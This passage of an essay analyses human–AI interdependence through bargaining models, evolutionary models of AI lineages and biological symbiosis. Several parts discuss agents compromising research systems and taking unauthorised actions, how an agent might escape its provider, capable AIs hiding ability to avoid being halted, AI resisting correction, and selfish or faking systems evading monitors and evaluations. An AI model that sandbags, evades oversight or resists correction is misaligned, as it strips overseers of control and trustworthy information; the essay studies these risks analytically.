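If people withdrew all of this support, the effects would take different lengths of time to appear. They could switch an agent off in seconds, while a data centre without grid power might run for hours or days on its generators. Broken parts would accumulate over months, and the lack of new chips might not stop the agent for years.

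Software can already cope with some breakdowns. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that training on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware. Automatic systems dealt with almost all the stoppages, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. But software can only restart the job, and somebody still has to replace a broken chip. Robots are a long way from taking over general physical work. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Robots may manage data centre repairs sooner, because data centres are more orderly than homes, but they would still need spare parts from factories that employ people.

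AI systems might have a reason to benefit people if people help them recover. Lo and Zhao (2026) build this idea into an evolutionary model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*.

Money and legal standing are easier to supply, because they need no factories, but agents mostly lack them too. An agent can control a cryptocurrency wallet, since anyone with the key can spend from it, but a power company or landlord will usually want a contract with someone it can sue. Most US states' electronic transactions laws let software form a contract without any person reviewing it, but the contract binds the people or companies that use the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held the airline liable for what the chatbot had told a customer.

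There may be a way around this. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under some American company laws, a person could set up a company, write an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept such a company. Even if they did, a person would still have to set it up, and a legislature could change the law to prevent it.

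### Able to work alone, but not free to leave

An agent that needs no help with its work still can't leave, because its provider decides where it runs, what it may do, and when to change or retire it.

OpenAI used these powers in the summer of 2026. On 20 July it shut down the service in which its models trained, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. On 7 August it restricted work on its new model, Astra, because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models for one kind of training fell by 59.2%. Other models received about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI could therefore set its most capable model aside for a while and keep most of its chips busy, but Astra could not move to another company.

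Providers may also give agents less autonomy than the agents can handle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that in the longest sessions with its coding agent, the time Claude worked before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that models could already work more autonomously than people let them.

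Agents took unauthorised actions in several incidents during 2026, so providers' control over them is imperfect. But an agent that can get around a restriction can't necessarily leave. Outside its provider's systems, it would still need someone else's chips and power, and would have to pay for them or use them unnoticed.

Some models have a limited ability to leave a conversation. In August 2025 Anthropic announced, in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*, that these models could end chats with persistently abusive users. Claude was to do this only as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect the user had failed, or if the user asked it to. Anthropic told it not to end a conversation with someone who might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The company was unsure whether Claude has any welfare to protect, but the measure required few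 resources, and in tests the model had shown a pattern of apparent distress when users pressed for harmful content.

Claude's ability to end a chat lets it leave only the task at hand. The user can immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Claude can't use the feature to refuse further training, move to another company or avoid retirement. Anthropic has also promised to keep the weights of the models it releases for as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. In Hirschman's terms, an interview gives a model some voice but no exit, and Anthropic hasn't promised to act on what a model asks for.

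Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose something much closer to a real ability to leave. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that the law should let sufficiently capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harms. Their argument is based on human safety and would hold even if AI systems had no feelings. They consider an AI whose goals conflict with people's. Under present law, its owners can switch it off or retrain it whenever they like, so it gains little from cooperating and might do better by disabling them first. People who foresee this have a reason to act before the AI does.

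Trade could change each side's choice between peace and attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Now suppose enforceable contracts add 2 to each side's payoff when both keep the peace. A side that expects peace now has a reason to cooperate, because it would get 5 by keeping the peace and only 4 by attacking. It would still attack if it expected an attack, so contracts make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

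Property matters because a promise of payment is worth nothing to an AI that can't keep what it earns. Property would also let an AI pay for its own computing, and perhaps take its work to another host if its owner were required to let it go. The AI would still need people to supply chips and power, but it could choose its suppliers.

One objection is that the gains from trade might not last. People have to offer something AI systems want, and if those systems could eventually make their own chips and run their own power plants, peace might be worth little to them. Another is that an AI with property could save, invest and buy the things people depend on. A right that makes an agent less likely to attack the programmer could therefore make the agent less dependent on her. It's also unclear who would hold the rights. Thousands of copies of a model can run at once, and a provider can retrain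 the model between one contract and the next, so a court would have to decide which copy or version had made the promise.

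## How unequal alternatives change the terms

A programmer who needs her agent more than the AI side needs her will probably have to accept worse terms than if their needs were equal. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, turned this observation into a general principle. Emerson, an American sociologist, argued that calling someone powerful means little unless we specify over whom, because power is a property of a relationship. He expressed the principle as an equation:

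power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A rises with how much she wants something A can provide, and falls with how easily she can get it elsewhere, taking into account the money and effort the alternatives require. Emerson defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, so A can have power without using it. A provider whose customers would pay double rather than leave has power over them even if it has never raised its price.

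Emerson also separated changes that make a demand easier to bear from changes that reduce the other side's power. A programmer who dislikes reviewing machine-written code might come to see it as the most interesting part of her job. She would feel better, but her employer could impose the next change just as easily. To weaken its hold on her, she has four options:

- She can want less of what it offers, perhaps by moving to work where AI matters less.
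- She can find another source, such as a second employer or her own unaided skill.
- She can get the other side to value her contribution more.
- She can deprive it of alternatives, usually by joining forces with the people who could replace her.

### Splitting the gains

Emerson's principle gives the direction of an effect but not its size. To calculate the size, economists often use a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. In this solution, two parties agree on the split that maximises the product of their gains, where a gain is what a party gets beyond its outside option. If they are dividing a fixed output and have equal bargaining power, each gets its outside option plus half the surplus, which is what they produce together beyond what they could produce apart.

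Suppose a person and the AI side produce 100 together. If *H* is what the person could produce alone and *A* is what the AI side could, the person gets

*H* + (100 − *H* − *A*)/2

| Situation | Person alone | AI side alone | Surplus | Person gets | AI side gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| The person has lost skill | 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| The AI side also needs less help | 40 | 55 | 5 | 42.5 | 57.5 |
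| The AI side needs even less help | 40 | 70 | None | 40, working alone | 70, working alone |

The person's skill loss raises the surplus from 30 to 50. Working together is now more valuable compared with separating, but the person gets 10 less from it. Someone who looked only at joint output would miss this change, because output stays at 100 until the person and the AI separate.

In the third row, the person accepts 42.5 because their alternative is now 40, although they could produce 60 alone before the relationship began. In the last row, the two sides can make 110 apart and only 100 together, so they separate, and the person is left with 40. If the person had kept their skill, they would never have had to accept less than 60. The two would have separated once the AI side could produce more than 40 alone, and the person would have gone back to 60. Skill therefore limits how bad the terms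 can get, and a person who loses it can end up with less than they could produce before the relationship, even though nobody has cheated or threatened them.

The equal split is an assumption, and the amounts depend on it. If the person can claim only a fifth of the surplus, they get 66 at the start and 50 after losing skill, a drop of 16 instead of 10. Economists also use a different rule, in which an outside option matters only when it is better than the deal on offer. If the starting point is an even division of the 100, the person then gets 60, 50 and 45 in the first three rows, so the terms still get worse at each step.

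### A limit on how independent AI can become

Mohseni applies the same reasoning to humanity and AI as a whole and asks when trade alone can keep people better off than they were before AI. In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | Share of the resources that people get, leaving 1 − *x* for the AI |
| *κ* | The AI's capability, meaning its output per unit of resources |
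| *θ* | The AI's independence, or the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without people's help, from 0 to 1 |
| *x̄* | Share people must get to keep supplying the labour and infrastructure the AI uses |
| *x*ₕ | Share people need to be as well off as they were before AI |
| *α* | The AI's alignment, or the weight it puts on people's payoff rather than its own goal, from 0 to 1 |

Consider an AI with an alignment of 0, which gives people resources only in return for something. With people's help it produces *κ*(1 − *x*). If it keeps all the resources and works alone, it produces *κθ*. It therefore gains from a deal only if people's share is below 1 − *θ*. People gain only if their share is above *x*ₕ, and they can't keep helping unless it is at least *x̄*. A share that satisfies everyone exists only if

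*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ)

In an example, Mohseni assumes that people get 1 − exp(−*sx*) from a share *x* of resources, where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their baseline is 1 − exp(−1), or about 0.63. If AI raises *s* to 3, they need only a third of the resources to match that baseline, so *x*ₕ is 1/3. With *x̄* at 0.05, the limit on independence is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

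At an independence of 0.5, the AI would accept giving people any share of the resources below a half, so both sides gain if people get between a third and a half. At 0.8, it would leave people less than a fifth. Even a fifth would give them a payoff of only 0.45, well below 0.63.

The condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. An AI that becomes ten times as capable produces ten times as much with or without people's help, so losing that help would still reduce its output by the same proportion. In this model, people can do well alongside an extremely capable AI if it needs them. If an AI doesn't need them, they can do badly even when it is only modestly capable.

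#### Bargaining power and the care that would have to replace trade

Below the limit, a good deal for people is possible but not guaranteed. An AI with more bargaining power, perhaps because it can wait longer or act faster, may get a deal that is worse for them. In one of Mohseni's examples, the AI's independence, its bargaining power and the damage people would suffer in a conflict rise together. People drop below their baseline when independence reaches about 0.34, roughly half the limit, at which point the AI's bargaining power is about 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the AI had all the bargaining power, people could fall below their baseline even while it depended on them completely, because it would give them only enough to keep them from refusing.

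Once trade no longer protects people, they stay above the baseline only if the AI cares about them. If the AI is fully independent and has all the bargaining power, and *s* is 3, the alignment required is about 0.48 at a capability of 1, 0.90 at 10 and 0.99 at 100. The required alignment rises because a more capable AI gives up more output for every unit of resources it leaves to people.

The exact numbers depend on the units in which the model measures each side's payoff. The requirement's approach to 1 also depends on what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, the premise that as AI becomes more capable, the value it places on extra resources grows without limit relative to their value to people. Across 16,384 combinations of settings, 42% required an alignment of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, and none did when it didn't grow. Both figures reflect the ranges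 chosen for the settings, so they aren't probabilities.

#### What skill loss adds

In Mohseni's model, people end up below their pre-AI baseline after a failed negotiation because the AI has harmed them in a conflict or outbid them for land, energy and materials. Skill loss can also leave people below that baseline, but the model does not include it.

People who can no longer do what they did before can end up worse off even if an AI takes nothing from them. In the worked example, the AI side takes nothing from the person when they separate, but the person gets 40 instead of 60. This weakens the reassurance, which Mohseni and critics both accept, that an AI which can get what it wants without touching anything people have would leave them no worse off than before.

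Skill loss may also reduce what the pair can produce together. If the person misses errors they used to catch, and joint output falls from 100 to 90, their share in the second row drops from 65 to 60. People can relearn, but meanwhile they would have to get by on the lower amount, and the other side could hold out.

### Who controls what the AI needs

People's help can be essential to AI without any particular person having leverage. In the first bargain above, the person gets 75 because nobody else can do the job. Suppose a second programmer has the same skills. If the first asks for 75, the second can offer 74, and they will undercut each other until the price reaches the 60 that either could earn alone. The AI side needs a programmer as much as before, but it now keeps 40 instead of 25.

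Mohseni proves that, in general, if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, each gets only what it would have had without a deal. People gain from being needed only if they control a chokepoint, an input the AI can't get from anyone else. They can also create one by agreeing not to undercut each other, which is the last of Emerson's four options. If several AI providers instead competed for the only qualified programmer, she could get up to 90 of the 100. But she can't get more than she adds, so once the AI side can produce 55 without her, she can get at most 45, however many providers want her.

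Control over AI chips, data centres or power is a more promising chokepoint than ordinary labour, but it gives leverage to whoever has that control. In a computed example, Mohseni assumes that an elite of 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. The elite needs no alignment from the AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92, while everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when independence is only 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni also assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and would suffer more in a conflict. With the elite's values for both, the majority also needs no alignment at an independence of 0.5.

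### Promises made before the balance shifts

If one side expects to become much stronger, the other has reason to doubt its promises. In the first bargain, the person gets 75 and the AI side 25. If further development raised joint output to 200, but also let the AI side produce 150 alone and the person only 40, the surplus from working together would be 10 and the person would get 45, down from 75. A person who can stop the development should do so, even though it would double joint output.

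A promise of 80 to the person would solve the problem if it were binding. The person would get 5 more than today, and the AI side would get 120 instead of 25. But the AI side could later leave and produce 150 without the person, so it would have reason to break the promise. Political scientists use the same reasoning to explain why declining states sometimes start wars they would rather avoid.

Mohseni concludes that people should set up ways to bind AI to future terms while they can still halt its development. If they wait, the stronger side will have more say over the binding terms too. Any such mechanism would also have to keep working on an AI that might later outthink whoever enforces it, and nobody has shown how to build one.

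Moderate goodwill from the AI can make the problem worse. In one simulated example, people halt development, leaving both sides worse off, in 65% of possible later situations if the AI doesn't care about them at all and in 86% if its alignment is 0.8. An AI that cares moderately gives people such a good deal at first that they have more to lose by continuing. These halts disappear once alignment reaches 0.998.

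People also have to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI gains by seeming less capable, whether or not its goals conflict with theirs. Mohseni shows that all capable AIs would hide their ability if they lost little enough by hiding it and such AIs were not too common. Tests would then fail to reveal capability when people most needed to know about it, so a rule for halting AI should not depend on capability alone.

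### AI systems that spread because people repair them

The bargaining models mostly treat AI as one party with fixed goals. But companies copy, modify and retire AI systems, so the kinds that spread fastest become the most common. Mohseni assumes that versions which keep more resources grow faster. Suppose caring versions leave a third of their resources to people and selfish ones leave nothing. If monitors catch 60% of the selfish versions and take half the resources of those they catch, selfish versions lose 30% on average. That is less than the third that caring versions give up, so the selfish versions still spread. If monitors catch 70%, the average loss is 35%, and the selfish versions die out.

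Lo and Zhao describe how helpful behaviour could spread without such penalties and without the AI systems wanting anything. They consider lineages, which are families of AI systems built from the same model or training recipe. Copies in a lineage share software and hardware, so one fault can disable them all. Some copies then need people to restore them, and people may choose to restore those that have been useful.

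A copy that helps people spends resources it could have used to finance more copies. If its work makes people healthier or richer, they may support AI in general, which helps competing lineages as much as its own. A lineage gains an advantage only if people treat it better than other lineages because it helped.

Suppose a shared failure occurs in 2% of AI generations, each a cycle of training and deployment lasting three months to a year. Helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, and after a failure people restore all the copies that helped and no others. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure wipes it out, while one that always helps survives every failure but grows 10% more slowly the rest of the time. The most successful lineage in the long run has 20% of its copies helping at any time, because it grows only 2% more slowly in normal generations and always has survivors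 to rebuild from.

Lo and Zhao's formula for the most successful share of helping copies, when people provide only repairs, is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/(2*q* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*h*ₐ/*h*ₚ)/(2*q* − 1)

Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure, *c* is the cost of helping, and *q* is how accurately people direct their repairs, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. *h*ₐ is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, and *h*ₚ is people's capacity to restore it. A negative result means that no helping survives. With *p* at 0.02 and *c* at 0.10, the formula gives the following results:

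| Accuracy of people's repairs | AI's own repair capacity relative to people's | Copies that help people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0% |

#### How the incentive ends

As AI becomes able to repair itself, it loses the incentive to help people well before it can do without their repairs. In this example, a lineage no longer gains from helping once its capacity to restore itself is about a fifth of people's capacity to restore it, however carefully people choose which copies to repair.

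A lineage can also spend resources on self-repair. With perfect targeting and *h*ₚ at 1, each unit spent on helping people yields 10 units of repair capacity after a failure. If the same unit spent on self-repair would yield 11, the most successful lineage stops helping altogether. The change is abrupt because the two are substitutes, and selection favours whichever yields more repair capacity per unit. Better self-repair technology could therefore end the arrangement with little warning.

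Growth in the number of AI systems has a similar effect if people's repair capacity is limited. Suppose a lineage's capacity to restore each copy is 3% of people's. If the number of copies grows tenfold while total human repair stays the same, each copy gets a tenth as much, and the ratio rises to 30%. Helping is then no longer in the AI's interest, although its technology hasn't changed. This dilution applies to repairs that use up labour or parts. A software patch can restore a million copies as easily as one, and Lo and Zhao treat such repairs separately.

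Poor targeting can end the incentive even if AI remains completely dependent. At the settings in the table, people must favour helpful copies with more than about 85.5% accuracy to sustain it, and finding out which copies have helped takes effort. If everyone benefits equally from more helpful AI, those who skip the effort do better than those who make it. Lo and Zhao find that people who target then die out over generations. Human reproduction is far too slow for this to matter in the next few years, but companies could free ride on one another in the same way much sooner.

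In the same model, more reliable AI leaves people with less power over it, because selection then favours independence from AI less often, and people need that independence to penalise AI systems. Lo and Zhao suppose that staying able to manage without AI slows people's growth in normal times but helps them when AI fails. If it reduces their growth by 30% and AI fails in 10% of human generations, selection favours staying independent a third of the time. If AI fails in only 3% of generations, that figure drops to a tenth.

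#### How much weight repairs can bear

People may need more help than selection favours. Lo and Zhao sampled 400,000 combinations of settings for lineages that couldn't repair themselves, and only 2.4% of them produced a large enough share of helping copies to sustain people. When people also gave helping copies extra resources in normal times, worth 20% of a copy's usual output, the figure rose to 36.4%. The ranges were illustrative, so these figures aren't forecasts, but they suggest that everyday rewards could matter more than help after rare disasters. Customers already provide such rewards by paying for useful models, though what they pay for isn't always good for people as a whole.

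Copies of one model may also behave too similarly for the insurance to work. A lineage gets the 20% result only if its copies choose separately whether to help. If they all make the same choice in each generation, selection favours either always helping or never helping, and helping becomes harder to sustain.

Even when people don't get enough help, AI systems' dependence on them offers some protection. If AI systems can't restore themselves, a decline in the human population exposes those systems to more failures, so they decline too, and people have a chance to recover. An AI that can repair itself well enough to keep growing isn't restrained in this way.

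### Comparative advantage, growth and law

Several writers expect people to keep good terms even when AI surpasses them at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni discusses, relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in whatever they are least bad at. Suppose an AI agent can write 100 functions or check 20 designs in an hour, and a programmer can write 2 functions or check 1 design. The agent is better at both, but each design she checks saves it three minutes, enough to write 5 more functions. As long as the supply of AI is limited, an hour of her work is worth up to 5 functions.

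Mohseni accepts that people add something because of comparative advantage, so *θ* is below 1, but replies that they need to add more than it costs to support them. If food and rent cost her the equivalent of 6 functions an hour, adding 5 won't be enough. If agents learn to check 100 designs an hour, each design she checks saves only 1 function, and she would do better to write 2 functions by hand. Smith recognises a similar exception, that if energy can be turned into computing power, it might be more profitable to starve people and build more AI.

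Others hope that growth will let people live on a small share of resources. This is partly true in the model. If AI makes resources 100 times as productive in human hands, people need only 1% of them to match their baseline, and the limit on independence rises from 0.67 to 0.95. Mohseni replies that an indifferent AI with nothing to fear from people still has no reason to give up even a small amount. But growth does reduce how much the AI needs to care. If human productivity rises in step with AI capability, the alignment required settles at about 0.73, even for a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power. People's safety might then depend on achieving modest goodwill, a much easier target than near-perfect alignment.

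The AI researcher Matthew Barnett goes further and argues that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees in the case where the AI's goals are limited and people want only to consume. But if people also want to be able to correct the AI, it has a reason to resist, and the better their corrections work, the more the AI must care about people to accept being corrected.

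Law might protect people regardless of AI systems' goals. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live on income from what they own, as pensioners do, if everyone accepts the same laws. In the worked example, a person who can produce only 40 but receives 20 a year from property has an outside option of 60. Income from property can therefore make up for lost skill in a negotiation, but only for people who own property.

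Law can also deter the mistreatment of people by penalizing it. At an independence of 0.8, AI gains too little from people's help to leave them the third of resources they need in Mohseni's case. A penalty worth more than about 13% of the AI's maximum output would be enough to change that. But if the AI becomes ten times as productive and the penalty stays the same size, the penalty is worth only about 1.3% of maximum output. Somebody also has to enforce the law. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on that AI's goodwill, and if the law is built into the AI itself, it is a form of alignment. This is a strong objection to law as a permanent substitute for alignment, but it matters less while courts are dealing with companies that have offices, bank accounts and directors.

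*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) is more optimistic about institutions. It proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people and AI each supply what the other needs. People and their institutions provide data, energy, maintenance, legal permission and public acceptance. Rules require monitoring, gradual release, audits and the ability to undo changes. On this view, stable coexistence is more likely when both sides gain, neither can push all its burdens onto the other, and there are ways to punish abuse and to leave.

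In Chakraborty's simulations, well-governed relationships reach a high level of coexistence with almost no domination, while too little or too much governance produces worse results. The model includes governance as a stabilising force, so the benefit of moderate amounts is unsurprising. The simulations also leave open Mohseni's question about what would keep the rules in force if AI stopped needing what people supply.

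The finding about excessive governance has independent support. In an example from Lo and Zhao, evaluators misjudge 10% of AI systems, genuinely helping people takes 10% of a system's output, and faking it takes 15%. Genuine help spreads fastest only if the penalty for failing an evaluation is between about 12% and 56% of a system's growth. Below that range, systems do better by ignoring the rules. Above it, genuinely helpful systems lose so much to mistaken penalties that systems faking help overtake them. More accurate evaluation would make stronger penalties safer to use.

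### Whether people are bargaining with AI or with its owner

A programmer's employer today decides what to pay her and buys the agent's services from a provider, so she doesn't negotiate her pay with the agent. In the worked example, the amount the AI side could produce alone is best understood as what her employer and the provider could earn if the agent did the work with nobody in her job. How they divide their part depends on the employer's alternatives. If it can easily switch providers, it may keep most of the money saved on her pay; otherwise, the provider can raise its price and take much of the saving.

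If the other party is whoever controls the AI, alignment in Mohseni's model measures how much those people care about everyone else. The danger remains, because owners who no longer need workers have less reason to share with them, but the substitution changes which parts of the argument are convincing. Courts can hold a company to a contract, so promises about future terms are more credible from an owner than from an AI that might outwit its enforcers. Owners may also have limited wants, although companies competing for market share can behave as if their wants were unlimited. The result about chokepoints applies fully, since a few companies control the most capable models and the chips they run on.

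Ownership matters in Lo and Zhao's account too, as they acknowledge that the organisations that build and deploy AI help determine which kinds spread. When OpenAI moved computing power from Astra to its other models, people chose which systems got resources, as in the theory, but only a handful of people were involved, and they acted for the company's own reasons. A lineage might therefore do well by being useful to its owner while doing little for anyone else.

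### What each result assumes

| Result | Assumptions behind it |
|---|---|
| Skill loss worsens a person's terms | What each side could get alone affects the split, and the person can't quickly regain the skill |
| Trade protects people only while AI independence is below a limit | The AI doesn't care about people, people can't impose costs on it, and any resources they get are lost to it |
| People's leverage disappears as AI advances | AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, and the costs people can impose on it don't keep up |
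| The alignment required approaches 1 | Extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI compared with their value to people |
| People halt development that could have benefited both sides | They are able to halt it, they know what will follow, and the AI can't bind itself |
| Interchangeable suppliers gain nothing from being needed | They compete on price and don't coordinate |
| Selection favours helpful AI | Copies fail together but act separately, the next generation inherits their behaviour, and people preferentially repair or reward those that help |
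| Autonomy or dilution ends helpfulness | People provide repairs but no everyday rewards, and AI systems can at least partly restore themselves |

Growing independence is probably the easiest of these assumptions to check, and Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still requires people. AI can't yet run without people, so people collectively still have a great deal of leverage. But an individual programmer may have very little, because her employer can replace her with a colleague or an agent, and the technicians who keep the data centres running don't negotiate on her behalf.

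## How living partners lose the ability to live apart

Many microbes have lost the ability to live without a host. Nguyen and colleagues ask why natural selection would remove this ability when keeping it appears to have no downside. A microbe that can live with or without a host seems to have an advantage over one that needs a host, just as a programmer who can work with or without her agent is in a stronger position than one who can't work without it.

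Biologists have studied the loss of independence between living partners more directly than anyone has studied it in people who use AI. They have separated more than a hundred pairs of organisms to see how one partner fared alone. In one laboratory, they watched a harmful infection become necessary for its host's survival.

### Why a microbe would give up living alone

Nguyen and colleagues' answer is that the option does cost something. In their model, a microbe divides its energy between reproducing and finding hosts. It reproduces at a rate *ρ* when free and at a higher rate *τ* inside a host, and it finds hosts at a rate that depends on *β*. Energy spent on reproduction raises *ρ* and *τ* but lowers *β*. A new variant spreads if it leaves more than one offspring on average:

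[*ρ* + *βHτ*/(*ν* − *σ*)] / (*βH* + *μ*) > 1

Here *H* is the density of unoccupied hosts, *μ* is the microbe's death rate outside a host, *ν* is its death rate inside one, and *σ* is the rate at which it multiplies along with its host. The two terms in the first bracket are what the microbe gains from reproducing alone and from finding a host. The second bracket accounts for how long it stays free before it finds a host or dies.

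In an invented example, every microbe lives for a month on average, and one that finds a host produces a fixed number of offspring in addition to those it produces by itself.

| Where the energy goes | Offspring produced by itself | Chance of finding a host | Total if a host adds 1 | Total if a host adds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to reproduction | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Some to each | 0.8 | 50% | 1.3 | 2.8 |
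| All to finding hosts | 0 | 80% | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The microbe that keeps both abilities does best when a host adds little, and the one that can't reproduce alone does best only when a host adds a great deal. Full dependence is also hard to reach because, as more microbes move in, fewer hosts remain free and searching for one brings less benefit. Nguyen and colleagues find that microbes end up partly dependent over a wide range of settings. They give up hosts altogether only if living in one is nearly useless or hosts are extremely scarce. They would always keep both abilities if searching for hosts took nothing away from reproduction.

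Some real microbes fit this pattern. The anthrax bacterium forms tough spores, which probably help it reach new hosts but use up energy, and it can't reproduce outside a host. The cholera bacterium forms no spores and can still reproduce in the environment. *Campylobacter jejuni*, a common cause of food poisoning, doesn't fit. It forms no spores but seems unable to reproduce outside a host.

Nguyen and colleagues also point out that many partners that look inseparable in nature can grow separately in a laboratory. A microbe that nobody has seen living alone may still be able to, just as METR's developers may have been able to do certain tasks without AI even though they refused to. A large gap in the model is that the host never changes, so the model can explain why a microbe becomes dependent but not how the host does.

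### How the ability disappears

Gerardo and Hurst (2017), in *Q&A*, describe several ways a partner can lose the ability to live alone. One is the decay of genes that a microbe no longer needs inside its host. A mutation that breaks one of these genes does no harm, so it can spread by chance. These microbes also often live in small populations and rarely exchange genes, which lets even slightly harmful mutations build up.

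Selection can also favour dropping a function that the partner already supplies, because carrying it out uses energy. Sometimes both partners do this. *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* (Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova, 2026) gives the example of mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria and produce most of the usable energy in complex cells. The host cell moved its energy production into the mitochondria, and many mitochondrial genes moved to the cell's nucleus, after which neither could survive without the other.

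An organism may also come to rely on its partner to develop. Bacteria normally live in the leaves of *Psychotria* plants and pass to the next generation on the seeds. Early researchers found that when they washed the bacteria off the seeds, the plants failed to develop.

Gerardo and Hurst note that a host that has adapted to a microbe's presence can suffer when it loses the microbe, even if the microbe never did anything useful for the host's ancestors. So a test that removes the microbe, like one that takes AI away from a programmer, doesn't show whether the partnership ever made the dependent party better off.

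Dependence also exposes an organism to its partner's weaknesses. Aphids rely on the bacterium *Buchnera* for nutrients missing from plant sap. *Buchnera* has accumulated so many mutations that a lot of its proteins work poorly and become unstable in heat. An aphid can therefore suffer in hot weather because its bacteria can't tolerate the temperature.

### Amoebae that came to need an infection

The biologist Kwang Jeon saw dependence develop in his laboratory after bacteria spontaneously infected a strain of amoebae. Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019) describe the case in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*. At first the infected amoebae were smaller, grew more slowly and coped badly with starvation, and some died. After Jeon had cultured them for five years without selecting for cooperation, they grew normally, although they still carried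 as many bacteria as before.

Jeon swapped nuclei between amoebae from the infected strain and amoebae of the original kind to test whether the host had changed or the bacteria had just become milder. A nucleus from the infected strain could no longer survive without the bacteria, so the host had changed.

*Gene switching in Amoeba proteus caused by endosymbiotic bacteria* (Jeon and Jeon, 2004) reports that each amoeba of this strain carries about 42,000 bacteria and dies if it loses them. Newly infected amoebae become dependent within 18 months, or about 200 cell generations. Dependence may also develop much faster. In *박테리아 감염에 의한 변이주 특이성 단백질의 손실*, Ahn and Park (1985) induced amoebae to take in bacteria from the established strain and found that after 50 days the amoebae could not live without them.

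Part of the mechanism involves an enzyme called SAM synthetase. Choi, Lee and colleagues (1997), in *Evidence for Simbiont-induced Alteration of a Host's Gene Expression*, found that infected amoebae had stopped using the gene for one form of it. The amoebae still had about half the normal enzyme activity, so they must have been getting the enzyme from another source. Jeon and Jeon later concluded that the bacteria switch the expression of the host's own genes for the enzyme. Since half the activity remained, this change may not be enough to explain why the amoebae die without the bacteria.

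Lorch and Jeon (1980), in *Resuscitation of amebae deprived of essential symbiotes*, tested whether the amoebae could recover after losing the bacteria they depended on. They removed the bacteria by keeping the amoebae at 26.5°C. Injecting new bacteria could save the amoebae at first, but not after long deprivation. Nuclei from the deprived amoebae still functioned when the researchers moved them into normal cells, which suggests that the lasting damage was elsewhere in the cell.

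All this evidence comes from one chance infection and the strains derived from it. It shows that a host can quickly come to need something that harmed it, but not how often this happens, because infections that kill all their hosts leave no dependent strain to study.

### Inherited partners and partners picked up from outside

In *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017) investigated what makes some hosts more dependent than others. They gathered published experiments on 106 partnerships between bacteria and hosts such as insects, plants, fungi and worms. In each one, researchers had removed the bacteria and measured how well the host survived, grew or reproduced.

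| Bacteria that researchers removed | Average fall in host fitness |
|---|---|
| Inherited from a parent | 52% |
| Picked up from the environment | 21% |
| Supplying nutrients | 43% |
| Defending against enemies | 28% |
| Supplying nutrients and inherited | 61% |
| Supplying nutrients and picked up from the environment | 19% |

Inheritance probably matters for two reasons. Bacteria that pass only from parent to offspring can't leave descendants unless their host does, so they gain by keeping it healthy. The same two lineages also stay together for many generations, which gives each time to adapt to the other. Bacteria that supply nutrients may create more dependence than bacteria that defend the host, because a host needs food in every generation but may not meet a particular enemy in each one.

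Fisher and colleagues found dates for 54 of the partnerships and saw no significant link between age and dependence, even though partners in older partnerships have had longer to lose abilities. Such dates are hard to estimate, so the study could have missed a weak link. But if age mattered as much as inheritance, the study would probably have detected it.

The pattern on inheritance has clear exceptions. Each generation of the giant tubeworm *Riftia pachyptila* takes in its bacteria from the sea and can't live without them. Aphids reliably pass a defensive bacterium called *Regiella insecticola* to their offspring, yet removing it does them no noticeable harm.

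The averages are also rough. After Fisher and colleagues allowed for how closely related the species were, the 95% credible intervals for the effect of inheritance just included zero, although their significance test still favoured a real difference. The figure for defensive bacteria depends on which enemies the researchers included, and at what density. Gerardo and Hurst add that an antibiotic may harm the host directly, which would make the bacteria look more useful than they were. But researchers often can't remove the bacteria that hosts need most, so the real gap between inherited and acquired partners may be wider. A comparison across species also can't establish that inheritance causes dependence.

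### When only one partner depends on the other

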